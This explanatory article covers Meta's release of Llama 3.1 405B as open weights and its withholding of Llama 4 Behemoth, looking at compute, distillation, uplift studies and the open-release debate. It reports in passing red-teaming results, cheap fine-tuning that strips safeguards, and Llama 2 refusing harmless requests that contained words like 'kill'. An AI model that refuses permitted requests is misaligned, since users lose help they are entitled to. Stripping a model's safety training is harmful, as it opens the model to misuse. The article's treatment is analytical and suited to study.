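# Why Meta released Llama 3.1 405B openly and never released Llama 4 Behemoth

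## Open weights, model size and Meta's releases before 2024

In July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time, for anyone to download. In April 2025 it announced a larger successor, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Meta may have withheld Behemoth because of safety concerns, because the model performed poorly, or because the company's organisation and strategy had changed.

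### What publishing the weights means

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence with conditions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (an API). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), whereas Meta at first released the weights of its Llama models.

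The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, cut off a user, or quickly replace a faulty version. Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher and the last-named author of the Llama 2 paper, said in a 2023 podcast interview, Super Data Science's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, that control is easy with an API but very hard once the weights are out, because anyone can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a chat model's weights so that it refuses dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo this.

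The developer also cannot recall the copies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, remarked in *Llama We Doing This Again?* that early users had found problems in a model that "cannot be unreleased or fully patched". He also noted that users of ordinary open-source software want security flaws fixed and install the repair, while people using a model for something harmful have no reason to install a fix that would stop it from helping them. One commenter on his post pointed out that "uncensored" versions of Llama 2 were already easy to get.

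Meta calls its Llama releases "open source", a label that others dispute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, rejected the label for Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under the Definition, a licence may not discriminate against groups of users or fields of work. Meta's licence does both, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission and the acceptable use policy rules out areas such as critical infrastructure and controlled substances. The Initiative did not object to Meta wanting to limit competitors, only to the name. A year later, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* complained that the Llama 3 licences kept the old restrictions and also shut out people in the European Union. The OSAI Index, which grades AI models on openness, reports that Llama 2's model card contains nothing about training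 data. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term, since it means only that the weights are available.

### Size, training compute and distillation

Parameter counts are the usual measure of a model's size, but they mean different things in different designs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For example, a hypothetical model might have 10 billion shared parameters and eight experts of 5 billion each, with a router that picks two experts per token. Its total size is 10 + 8 × 5 = 50 billion parameters, and its active size is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 billion. It needs as much memory as a dense 50-billion-parameter model, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, but it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense 20-billion-parameter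 model.

On the Latent Space podcast, Scialom answered listeners who had asked why Meta stayed with dense models through Llama 3. He said a dense model is just a mixture of experts with one expert, a setting his team had not yet optimised much. Llama 3.1 405B is dense and Behemoth was a mixture of experts, so their headline sizes are not directly comparable.

Training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training, gives a fairer comparison. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

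training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. If a developer trained the invented model above on 10 trillion tokens, the rule would give 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense 50-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but it is good enough to rank models by training compute.

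A very large model can also be useful without being released, through distillation. The developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or it may train on text that the teacher wrote. The developer hopes to get a student that is better than its size would suggest and much cheaper to run than the teacher. Meta's Joe Spisak described the 405B model as "a massive teacher for other models" in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, and said the company had planned that use all along. A company can therefore announce a flagship model, release only its students, and still benefit from having trained it.

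### Llama 1: a restricted release that leaked

Meta's first Llama models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 4 Behemoth. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described four dense models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They trained the models for longer than was usual at those sizes, reasoning that a small model takes more compute to train to a given standard but less to run afterwards. The 13B (13-billion-parameter) model beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. The 65B model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token.

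In February 2023 Meta released all four models to the research community. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method with no central server to shut down. One person filed a request on Meta's code repository to add the torrent link. A company spokesperson responded that Meta aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them.

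Meta's restrictions on access to the Llama 1 weights lasted a few weeks at most, and it took only one recipient to leak the weights. The leak mostly helped people who were willing to ignore the licence. Jon Krohn, who interviewed Scialom for Super Data Science, said his own firm could not use Llama 1, or the chat models that Stanford and Berkeley researchers had built from it, in its products because the terms allowed only academic use.

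### Llama 2: an open release with one size missing

Meta stopped vetting researchers and allowed commercial use when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model. Meta used human feedback to make the chat models. People compared pairs of answers, and training made the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. The paper also argues that openness would let outside researchers and companies help find and fix the models' faults, and let smaller organisations build on the technology without paying to train it from scratch.

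Meta did a lot of safety work on Llama 2 by the standards of an open release. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Over several rounds on the 7B model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta separately tested whether the model could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues called the findings marginal. Mowshowitz objected that, as far as the paper showed, the testers had only typed prompts. Prompting is a realistic way to attack a closed model, but anyone who downloads Llama 2 can also retrain it, which is the easiest way around its safeguards.

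Scialom thought language models were not yet dangerous enough to keep closed. He did not deny that open release carries more risk, and thought Meta should therefore err towards caution when training its models. Users soon complained that Llama 2 was too cautious, refusing harmless requests that contained words like "kill".

Meta also trained a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, which appears throughout the paper's results. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they were not releasing it, and explained in a footnote that they were delaying it "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

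The Llama 2 paper's safety results probably help explain why the 34B chat model needed more testing. Touvron and colleagues gave each chat model roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters scored every answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if the majority gave it a 1 or a 2. Mowshowitz read the resulting chart as showing a violation rate of about 4% for Llama 2 and 7% for ChatGPT. The 34B model did worse than the other Llama 2 chat models. Touvron and colleagues observed that its violation rate looked similar to that of Falcon, an earlier open model they ranked behind Llama 2 overall. The two numbers they put after that remark, 3.88 and 4.45, are easy to mistake for violation rates but make more sense as average scores out of five. Falcon's would be the lower score because its safe answers were often short and unhelpful.

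Other measurements in the paper show no sign of trouble. The table compares the withheld size with the three that Meta published. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, TruthfulQA measures how often answers are both true and informative, and the toxicity column gives the share of toxic outputs on a standard test. Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens, and the compute figures come from applying the rule of thumb to that number.

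| Llama 2 size | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, base model | TruthfulQA, chat model | Toxicity, chat model | Released July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45.3 | 57.0% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8 | 62.2% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 34B | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 67.2% | 0.02% | No |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 | 64.1% | 0.01% | Yes |

Weak performance is a poor explanation for the missing 34B model. Its exam score falls between those of the next smaller and next larger models, as expected, and its chat version had the best truthfulness score of the four. A fault in the original training also seems unlikely, because the base 34B model produced slightly less toxic text than any of the other three base models. Its training did use more processor hours than expected, 60% of the 70B model's total where the rule of thumb predicts 49%, possibly because its processors ran at the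 lower power limit that Meta used on its production cluster. If the bad safety result was real, the cause more likely lay in the later fine-tuning.

Scialom gave a fuller explanation than the footnote. Krohn had noticed the odd result in the chart and guessed that Meta held the model back because of it, which Scialom said was "absolutely correct" and one of the main reasons. His team did not know the cause. He said it could have been an error in the evaluation or a badly fine-tuned model, but they had not had time to investigate. He saw no point in spending another one to three weeks on it when the smaller models and the most capable one were ready.

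That makes the safety concern look genuine, though Meta gave up very little by leaving out a middle size. The problem was how often the 34B chat model gave unacceptable answers. Meta doesn't seem to have thought the 34B was too capable to publish, since the 70B came out the same day and beat it on every group of benchmarks in the paper. Yet Meta also withheld the base 34B model, which had no safety tuning to go wrong, while publishing the other three base models with advice to tune them before use. Meta gave no separate reason in the footnote for withholding the base model, and neither did Scialom.

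The next month, in *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained the Llama 2 weights, including those of the unreleased 34B, on another 500 billion tokens, mostly computer code. They published the resulting 34B model in three versions, under the same licence as Llama 2. For the instruction-following version, they reused Llama 2's human-feedback data so that it would inherit the earlier models' safety behaviour. Meta was evidently willing to publish a model built from the withheld weights once it had retrained them for another purpose.

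Meta never released the general-purpose 34B model. In December 2026, more than three years after Meta had described the release as delayed, the research organisation Epoch AI still listed its weights as closed in *Llama 2-34B*.

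## July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B and explains why

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It had released earlier versions of the two smaller models in April, while the largest was still training. Meta had left the 34B model out of the Llama 2 release, but this time it released every size. It also published a technical paper by its Llama team, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and an open letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that publishing such models was good for developers, Meta and the world.

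### The model and its licence

Meta published each size as both a base model and an instruction-tuned model, the counterpart of Llama 2's chat models. It held back experimental versions that could also handle images, video and speech. The Llama team wrote that these were still under development.

The flagship 405B is a dense model. The team chose that design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and the choice seems to have worked, since they saw few sudden jumps in the model's error and never had to intervene to correct one. Hardware caused more problems. Training ran on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors at once, and the team counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period.

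The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Llama team reports the same figure, which is about 45 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. (The team says "almost 50×", which fits the 1.8 trillion tokens it gives for Llama 2 better than the 2 trillion in the Llama 2 paper.) According to the model card on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, training the 405B took 30.84 million processor hours. That would be about 78 days on 16,384 processors running continuously.

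To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gave a size of 402 billion parameters. Meta trained the two smaller models for much longer than the same trend implied was optimal, which makes them better for their size and therefore cheaper to use. For the 405B, Meta wanted the best model it could train with its computing budget, even if few people could run it.

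The table compares the instruction-tuned 405B with closed models of the time, using the Llama team's figures. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and MATH of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
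| HumanEval | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

On all four tests, the 405B scored higher than the older GPT-4 and slightly lower than GPT-4o. Meta was giving away a model nearly as good as its rivals' best.

The licence was free of charge and kept the restrictions that had annoyed the Open Source Initiative, including the 700-million-user limit. *Case-in-Point*, a post on the Initiative's discussion forum, dismissed it as the Llama 2 licence with a few minor changes.

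The important change, announced in Meta's launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), was that developers could now use the models' outputs to improve other models. If they distributed the result, its name had to begin with "Llama". The new permission let developers use the 405B as a teacher for distillation, which is probably how most of them could benefit from it. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Meta therefore also prepared an 8-bit version, which needs about half the space and fits on one such server. Even so, Meta conceded that the average developer would find a model of this size hard to work with.

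### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg opened the letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the history of Linux, the free operating system that overtook the proprietary versions of Unix sold by the big computer companies. He expected AI to develop in a similar way.

He argued that open weights let developers train a model further on their own data, run it without sending that data to anyone, and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the model or the terms. He also thought they would pay less. These benefits don't depend on Meta's circumstances, since a hospital or a start-up would gain as much from equally good weights published by anyone else, and would gain more as the models improved.

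Zuckerberg's account of how openness served Meta's own interests began with Apple, which controls what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone and takes a cut of Meta's revenue. TIME traced his commitment to openness to Meta's long struggle with Apple. He did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. A private model would also have kept Meta independent, but Meta published Llama so that outsiders would build tools, chips and efficiency improvements around it that Meta could use too.

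Zuckerberg had roughly estimated the possible savings in April, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so it would save billions if outsiders found ways to run the models 10% more cheaply. The Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server and data centre designs, was a precedent. Suppliers standardised on the designs, prices fell, and by his account Meta saved billions of dollars.

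He also thought that Meta would lose little by publishing. Competitors had models of similar quality, so releasing the 405B gave away no great lead, and Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, did not rely on selling access to models. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball described the strategy as "commoditizing your complements", which means lowering the price of things people use alongside what you sell. Ball didn't think this made the letter insincere. Zuckerberg had argued publicly that openness was good for Meta as well as for the world.

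Meta differed a little less from companies that sell model access than the letter suggested. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had deals with the major cloud companies offering Llama 2, and that the 700-million-user clause was meant to make the largest of them negotiate a share of their revenue with Meta. He did not know whether the money would be significant.

These arguments about Meta's interests all depend on its position in 2024. If Meta charged for its models, or had one well ahead of everyone else's, it would have much more to lose by publishing the weights.

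Zuckerberg's safety argument, by contrast, is mostly about AI in general. He distinguished unintentional harm, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, from intentional harm, where someone uses a model to hurt people. He thought open models would cause less unintentional harm because outsiders could help find their faults, an argument also made in the Llama 2 paper. This reasoning applies to any open-weight model, but outsiders can examine only what the developer publishes, and the Llama team described the training data in general terms without releasing it.

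To assess the risk of intentional harm, Zuckerberg proposed starting with whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with a search engine, because models learn from information already on the internet. Any developer could apply this test, whether its models are open or closed. But the result applies only to one model at one time, so Meta would have to repeat the test for each stronger model.

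Zuckerberg accepted that future models might pass that baseline. In that case, he argued, if everyone had models of the same generation, governments and large institutions could use theirs to keep small groups of criminals in check because they have more computing power.

He argued that secrecy would not keep models from hostile states, which have plenty of computing power of their own. China is good at espionage, he reasoned, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it stealing their weights. He concluded that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while universities and small businesses went without. This argument gets weaker if developers get better at guarding their weights.

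### The uplift studies

Meta had tested Llama 3 against the search-engine baseline in two studies of uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. Both studies compared people who had only the internet with people who also had Llama 3.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a companion paper by Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes the cyberattack study in most detail. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise without a language model, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty with help from the 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on the target machine, and timed each phase.

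With the model, novices completed 22% more phases on average and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved under two minutes on each. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, so differences that size could easily be due to chance. No novice finished all the phases of either exercise.

This is decent evidence that the 405B did not turn beginners into capable hackers within an hour, but it may still have helped them. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledged, so a 22% gain might well be real. Everyone used the model in the second exercise, so practice from the first may have made the model look more helpful than it was. It may also have looked less helpful than it was because some sessions ran into people's meetings and some volunteers let it finish long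 answers when observers wanted the full output.

In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The remaining teams could also use Llama 3, which the researchers had connected to web search, calculation software and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the chance of success, using a procedure meant to even out differences between judges.

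Plans written with Llama 3 did not score significantly better, even when the researchers looked separately at the 70B and the 405B, and at chemical and biological scenarios. The Llama team therefore concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. Of everything Meta published that day, this conclusion comes closest to a stated safety reason for the release.

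The design was better than the cyber study's in some ways, since it had a separate control group and the researchers ran a preliminary study to work out how many participants they needed. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The teams also only wrote plans and did no laboratory work, where practical troubleshooting might matter more than a well-written document.

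Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version with safety training, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove that training. The group cited earlier research that had removed Llama 2's safeguards for only $200.

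The criticism was wrong about Meta's phishing test, in which models tried to talk simulated victims into opening malicious files or revealing secrets. Wan and colleagues ran that test on "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 that lacked the safety tuning. Human graders gave the 405B 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The criticism still applies to the weapons study, which covered the more serious risk, because the Llama team does not say which version the participants used. If the model refused some of their questions, the study would have understated what a determined group could get from it.

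Llama 3 also showed limited ability in Meta's other cyber tests. In 85 attempts to carry out a simulated ransomware attack alone, it never exploited a weakness in the target machine. It did outperform GPT-4 Turbo by about 22% at exploiting flaws in toy programs. The ransomware test used simple prompting, and Wan and colleagues noted that skilled attackers might get better results by fine-tuning the model or building better software around it.

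In its public summary, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. That was probably right, even if the testing was weaker than it should have been. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz, usually a critic of open releases, doubted that Meta's tests would have caught a problem but assumed there was none. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, also found that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks compared with public sources.

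That judgement soon stopped being true of the best models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the following year, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

### Objections to the letter

Andrea Miotti, executive director of the safety group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg had ignored the advantage attackers can have over defenders. A virus can spread in days, while a treatment can take years to deploy, so having more computing power may not help the defenders.

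Patel had raised much the same point with Zuckerberg in April. Zuckerberg answered that in computer security, he expected someone with a weak AI to have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons were different, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that everything worked like computer security. He suggested that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training, and agreed that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk. He therefore could not confidently apply the balance-of-power argument to biological weapons, and the case for publishing the 405B rested on the finding that it added little to what people could already do with a search engine.

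Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, objected that large actors are not always benevolent. He warned that authoritarian states could use Llama to tighten their hold on power, and that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation would do most damage in countries with weak institutions and few resources. Judging by the April interview, Zuckerberg would reply to the first point that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a powerful AI that nobody else had. Open release at least keeps any one of them from having a monopoly. It does much less for the poorer countries Chaudhry described, because Zuckerberg's own account relies on actors with more computing power to keep others in check.

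Miotti also criticized the argument about theft, saying Zuckerberg admits that hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg could reply that if China will get the weights anyway, keeping them closed mainly disadvantages everyone else. That reply works for states with good intelligence services, but not for a small terrorist group, which probably could not steal the weights from Meta yet could download them. To address the risk from such groups, Zuckerberg would have to rely on the uplift studies.

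Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* noted that nobody can recall published weights, and contrasted Llama with the image generator in Google's Gemini, which Google switched off when it malfunctioned. This limits the benefit of the wide scrutiny described in the letter, since finding a fault does not repair the copies already in use. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

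The letter also had a political side. Bills in California and Washington would have limited which models companies could release openly, and TIME called the letter "a deft political move". Miotti saw it as part of a trend of technology executives refusing responsibility for the damage their products might do. Meta stood to gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check Zuckerberg's arguments carefully but doesn't show that they are false.

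### What Zuckerberg had not promised

Mowshowitz complained that the letter abandoned any sense of balance. Earlier in the year, Meta and Zuckerberg had both been more guarded. In a March submission to the US government, Meta (2024) called openness part of its "corporate DNA" but added that the company was "not dogmatic" and saw a trade-off between risk and reward in any kind of release. In April, Zuckerberg told Patel that he strongly favoured open source but had not committed to "releasing every single thing that we do".

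Zuckerberg first said that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract, but said he was concerned less with which harmful behaviours a model showed than with which ones Meta could not mitigate. Patel pointed out that users can remove mitigations made through fine-tuning, and Zuckerberg agreed that some people acting in bad faith would try.

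That makes the condition stricter than it sounds, because a determined user can remove most safeguards from an open model. The condition was also vague. Patel suggested that Meta write down in advance which findings would stop a release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on more ordinary harms such as fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the main problem for at least the next generation of models.

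The other condition was commercial. Patel asked whether Zuckerberg would publish a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, if it was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he answered. He explained that Meta tended to publish its infrastructure but not its products, and had never released the code for Instagram. If the model became more of the product, he said, publishing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be commoditizing its own product. He did not think Meta had reached that point.

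Before the 405B had finished training, Zuckerberg had named a safety reason and a business reason that might lead Meta to keep a later model closed. He did not mention poor performance, but a company doesn't need a special policy to withhold a weak model. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, returning to a reservation he had voiced more than a year earlier (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

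## April 2025: Meta announces Behemoth and releases two smaller models

In January 2025, commenting on Meta's quarterly results, Zuckerberg said Meta had wanted Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, and "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that outperformed Meta's and had cost far less to train than many leading models. The release reportedly caused panic at Meta, according to VentureBeat.

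On Saturday 5 April 2025 Zuckerberg presented four Llama 4 models in a video. Anyone could download two of them, Scout and Maverick, that day. Meta had not yet released the other two, Behemoth and a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

### The three models Meta described

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives specifications for every model except the reasoning model. The three models it specifies are all mixtures of experts, which Meta had not used for Llama before, and they work with images as well as text.

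| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Weights released 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | No |

(Zuckerberg put Behemoth at "more than 2 trillion" in the video.)

In Maverick's expert layers, each token goes through one shared expert and one of the 128 others, so Maverick's active size is no larger than Scout's. Behemoth has the same number of experts as Scout, so its experts must be many times larger than Scout's.

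Meta chose the sizes of the two smaller models to suit its own products. Scout fits on a single H100 processor if its weights are compressed to 4 bits each, and Maverick fits on one server with eight H100s. Zuckerberg told Patel later that month that Meta wanted models that fit on one machine and respond quickly, especially for voice. He said nobody would want to run a model like Behemoth in a consumer product. Behemoth's weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter, more than three eight-H100 servers can hold.

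The licence for Scout and Maverick kept the 700-million-user limit. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, reports that the licence also withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. Every Llama 4 model handles images, so that restriction covered the whole family.

### How much larger Behemoth was than the 405B

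In the launch post, Meta put its overall training data at more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth has nearly five times as many parameters in total but uses fewer per token, so the increase comes entirely from training on more data. The increase was much smaller than the 45-fold jump from Llama 2 70B to the 405B, but Meta expected a mixture of experts to give better results than a dense model for the same compute.

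The 30 trillion token figure may not be specific to Behemoth. Meta gave it directly after a sentence about pre-training Behemoth, and many readers connected the two, including VentureBeat and Glenn Lockwood in his technical notes on Llama 4. But Meta called it the "overall data mixture", and most of the surrounding passage is about the Llama 4 models in general. The model cards report about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The survey *The Llama 4 Herd* treats the 30 trillion as a figure given in the context of Behemoth and warns readers not to confuse it with the Scout and Maverick figures.

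If Behemoth trained on as many tokens as Maverick, its compute would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the 405B's. With Scout's token count, it would be 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Behemoth was still training in April, so even a correct figure for that month might not have been final.

Meta had enough hardware and time for a training run of the size people usually assume, about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It used 32,000 processors for Behemoth and reported 390 trillion operations per second on each, so the run would have taken about 48 days. Zuckerberg had said in January, more than nine weeks before the announcement, that the larger model was looking good. This doesn't prove that Meta used 30 trillion tokens, but 5 × 10²⁵ operations is a reasonable estimate, and Behemoth probably took between one and two times as much compute as the 405B.

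The two models Meta did release took far less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B, the flagship it had released openly the year before. The same rule gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, or about 11% and 6% of the 405B's compute. Together they took 7.38 million processor hours, less than a quarter of the 405B's total.

### Meta's benchmark claims

Meta claimed that on several science and mathematics benchmarks Behemoth scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. VentureBeat reported that Behemoth scored 95.0 on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems), 73.7 on GPQA Diamond (a subset of the graduate-level GPQA science questions) and 82.2 on MMLU Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam). Meta ran these tests itself, and outsiders could not repeat them because they could not download the model.

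Meta left the leading reasoning models out of the comparison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Behemoth fell behind three of them: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. VentureBeat compared Behemoth with o1 and R1 on three tests, but one comparison is invalid because it sets Behemoth's MMLU Pro score against the other models' scores on the easier MMLU. The gaps on the other two tests were small. On MATH-500, R1 (97.3) and o1 (96.4) both scored slightly higher than Behemoth. On GPQA Diamond, Behemoth scored between o1 (75.7) and R1 (71.5). The scores for o1 and R1 came from DeepSeek's launch chart, and two-point differences between tests run by different companies don't mean much.

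There was a fair reason to leave these models out, since reasoning models use much more computation per answer and Meta was planning a separate one. In the body of the post, Meta also limited its broadest claim to "non-reasoning models". Zuckerberg was less careful in his video, where he called Behemoth "already the highest performing base model in the world". "Base model" normally means a model before fine-tuning, so this claim too was narrower than it may have sounded.

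But developers in April 2025 could also choose a reasoning model, and the weights of DeepSeek's R1 were already public. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so it is much easier to host than Behemoth, though it writes more tokens per answer. Llama 3.1 405B had been close to the best closed models of its day, whereas Behemoth would have given people roughly the mathematical and scientific ability they could already get from R1, in a model three times the size. Behemoth could handle images, which R1 could not, and Meta also claimed leading results for it on image and multilingual tests.

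Behemoth was still a big improvement on Meta's previous flagship. This table combines Behemoth's scores with those from the Llama 4 model card, as reproduced in *The Llama 4 Herd*. All the figures come from Meta.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training | 73.7 | 82.2 |

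Most of that improvement was already available in Maverick, which anyone could download.

### Behemoth as a teacher

Meta partly credited Maverick's results to Behemoth, which had served as the teacher when Meta trained Maverick by distillation. Distilling from such a large model normally takes a lot of extra compute, because the teacher has to process the text that the student learns from. Meta avoided most of this through what it called codistillation, in which it reused the predictions Behemoth was already making during its own pre-training as targets for Maverick. It ran Behemoth separately only for data added later.

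Meta trained Maverick on both the probabilities Behemoth assigned to possible next tokens and the actual next token, changing the balance between the two as training went on. It reported "substantial quality improvements" from this method, but the post doesn't compare Maverick with a version trained without a teacher model. It is also unclear how much Behemoth contributed to Scout, because Meta credited distillation for both models in its opening summary but mentioned only Maverick when it explained the method.

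The best evidence that the method helped is that Maverick matched the 405B with about 6% of the training compute, though better data and the mixture-of-experts design probably account for some of that efficiency. Before instruction tuning, Maverick scored 85.5 on MMLU, against 85.2 for the 405B, and 61.2 on MATH, against 53.5. It did worse on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, with 31.7 against 34.3.

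Meta therefore benefited from Behemoth before finishing it and without publishing it. Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation could capture perhaps 90 or 95% of a model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. Maverick roughly fits that description. It reached 95% of Behemoth's score on GPQA Diamond with a fifth of the total parameters and 6% of the active ones. On these figures, people who had Maverick lost little by not having Behemoth, although benchmark scores are only a rough measure of intelligence and Behemoth might have pulled further ahead once finished.

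Without Behemoth's weights, outside developers could not distill it into models for their own purposes, as Meta had encouraged them to do with the 405B. They had to start from Maverick, the student model that Meta had designed for its products.

### What Meta promised

Meta wrote in the launch post that it was "not yet releasing Llama 4 Behemoth as it is still training". The word "yet" implies that a release would follow, and Meta gave no other reason for waiting. It didn't give a release date or say that Behemoth's weights would be available to download, as it had for Scout and Maverick. Meta had similarly described the 34B version of Llama 2 as delayed, then never released it.

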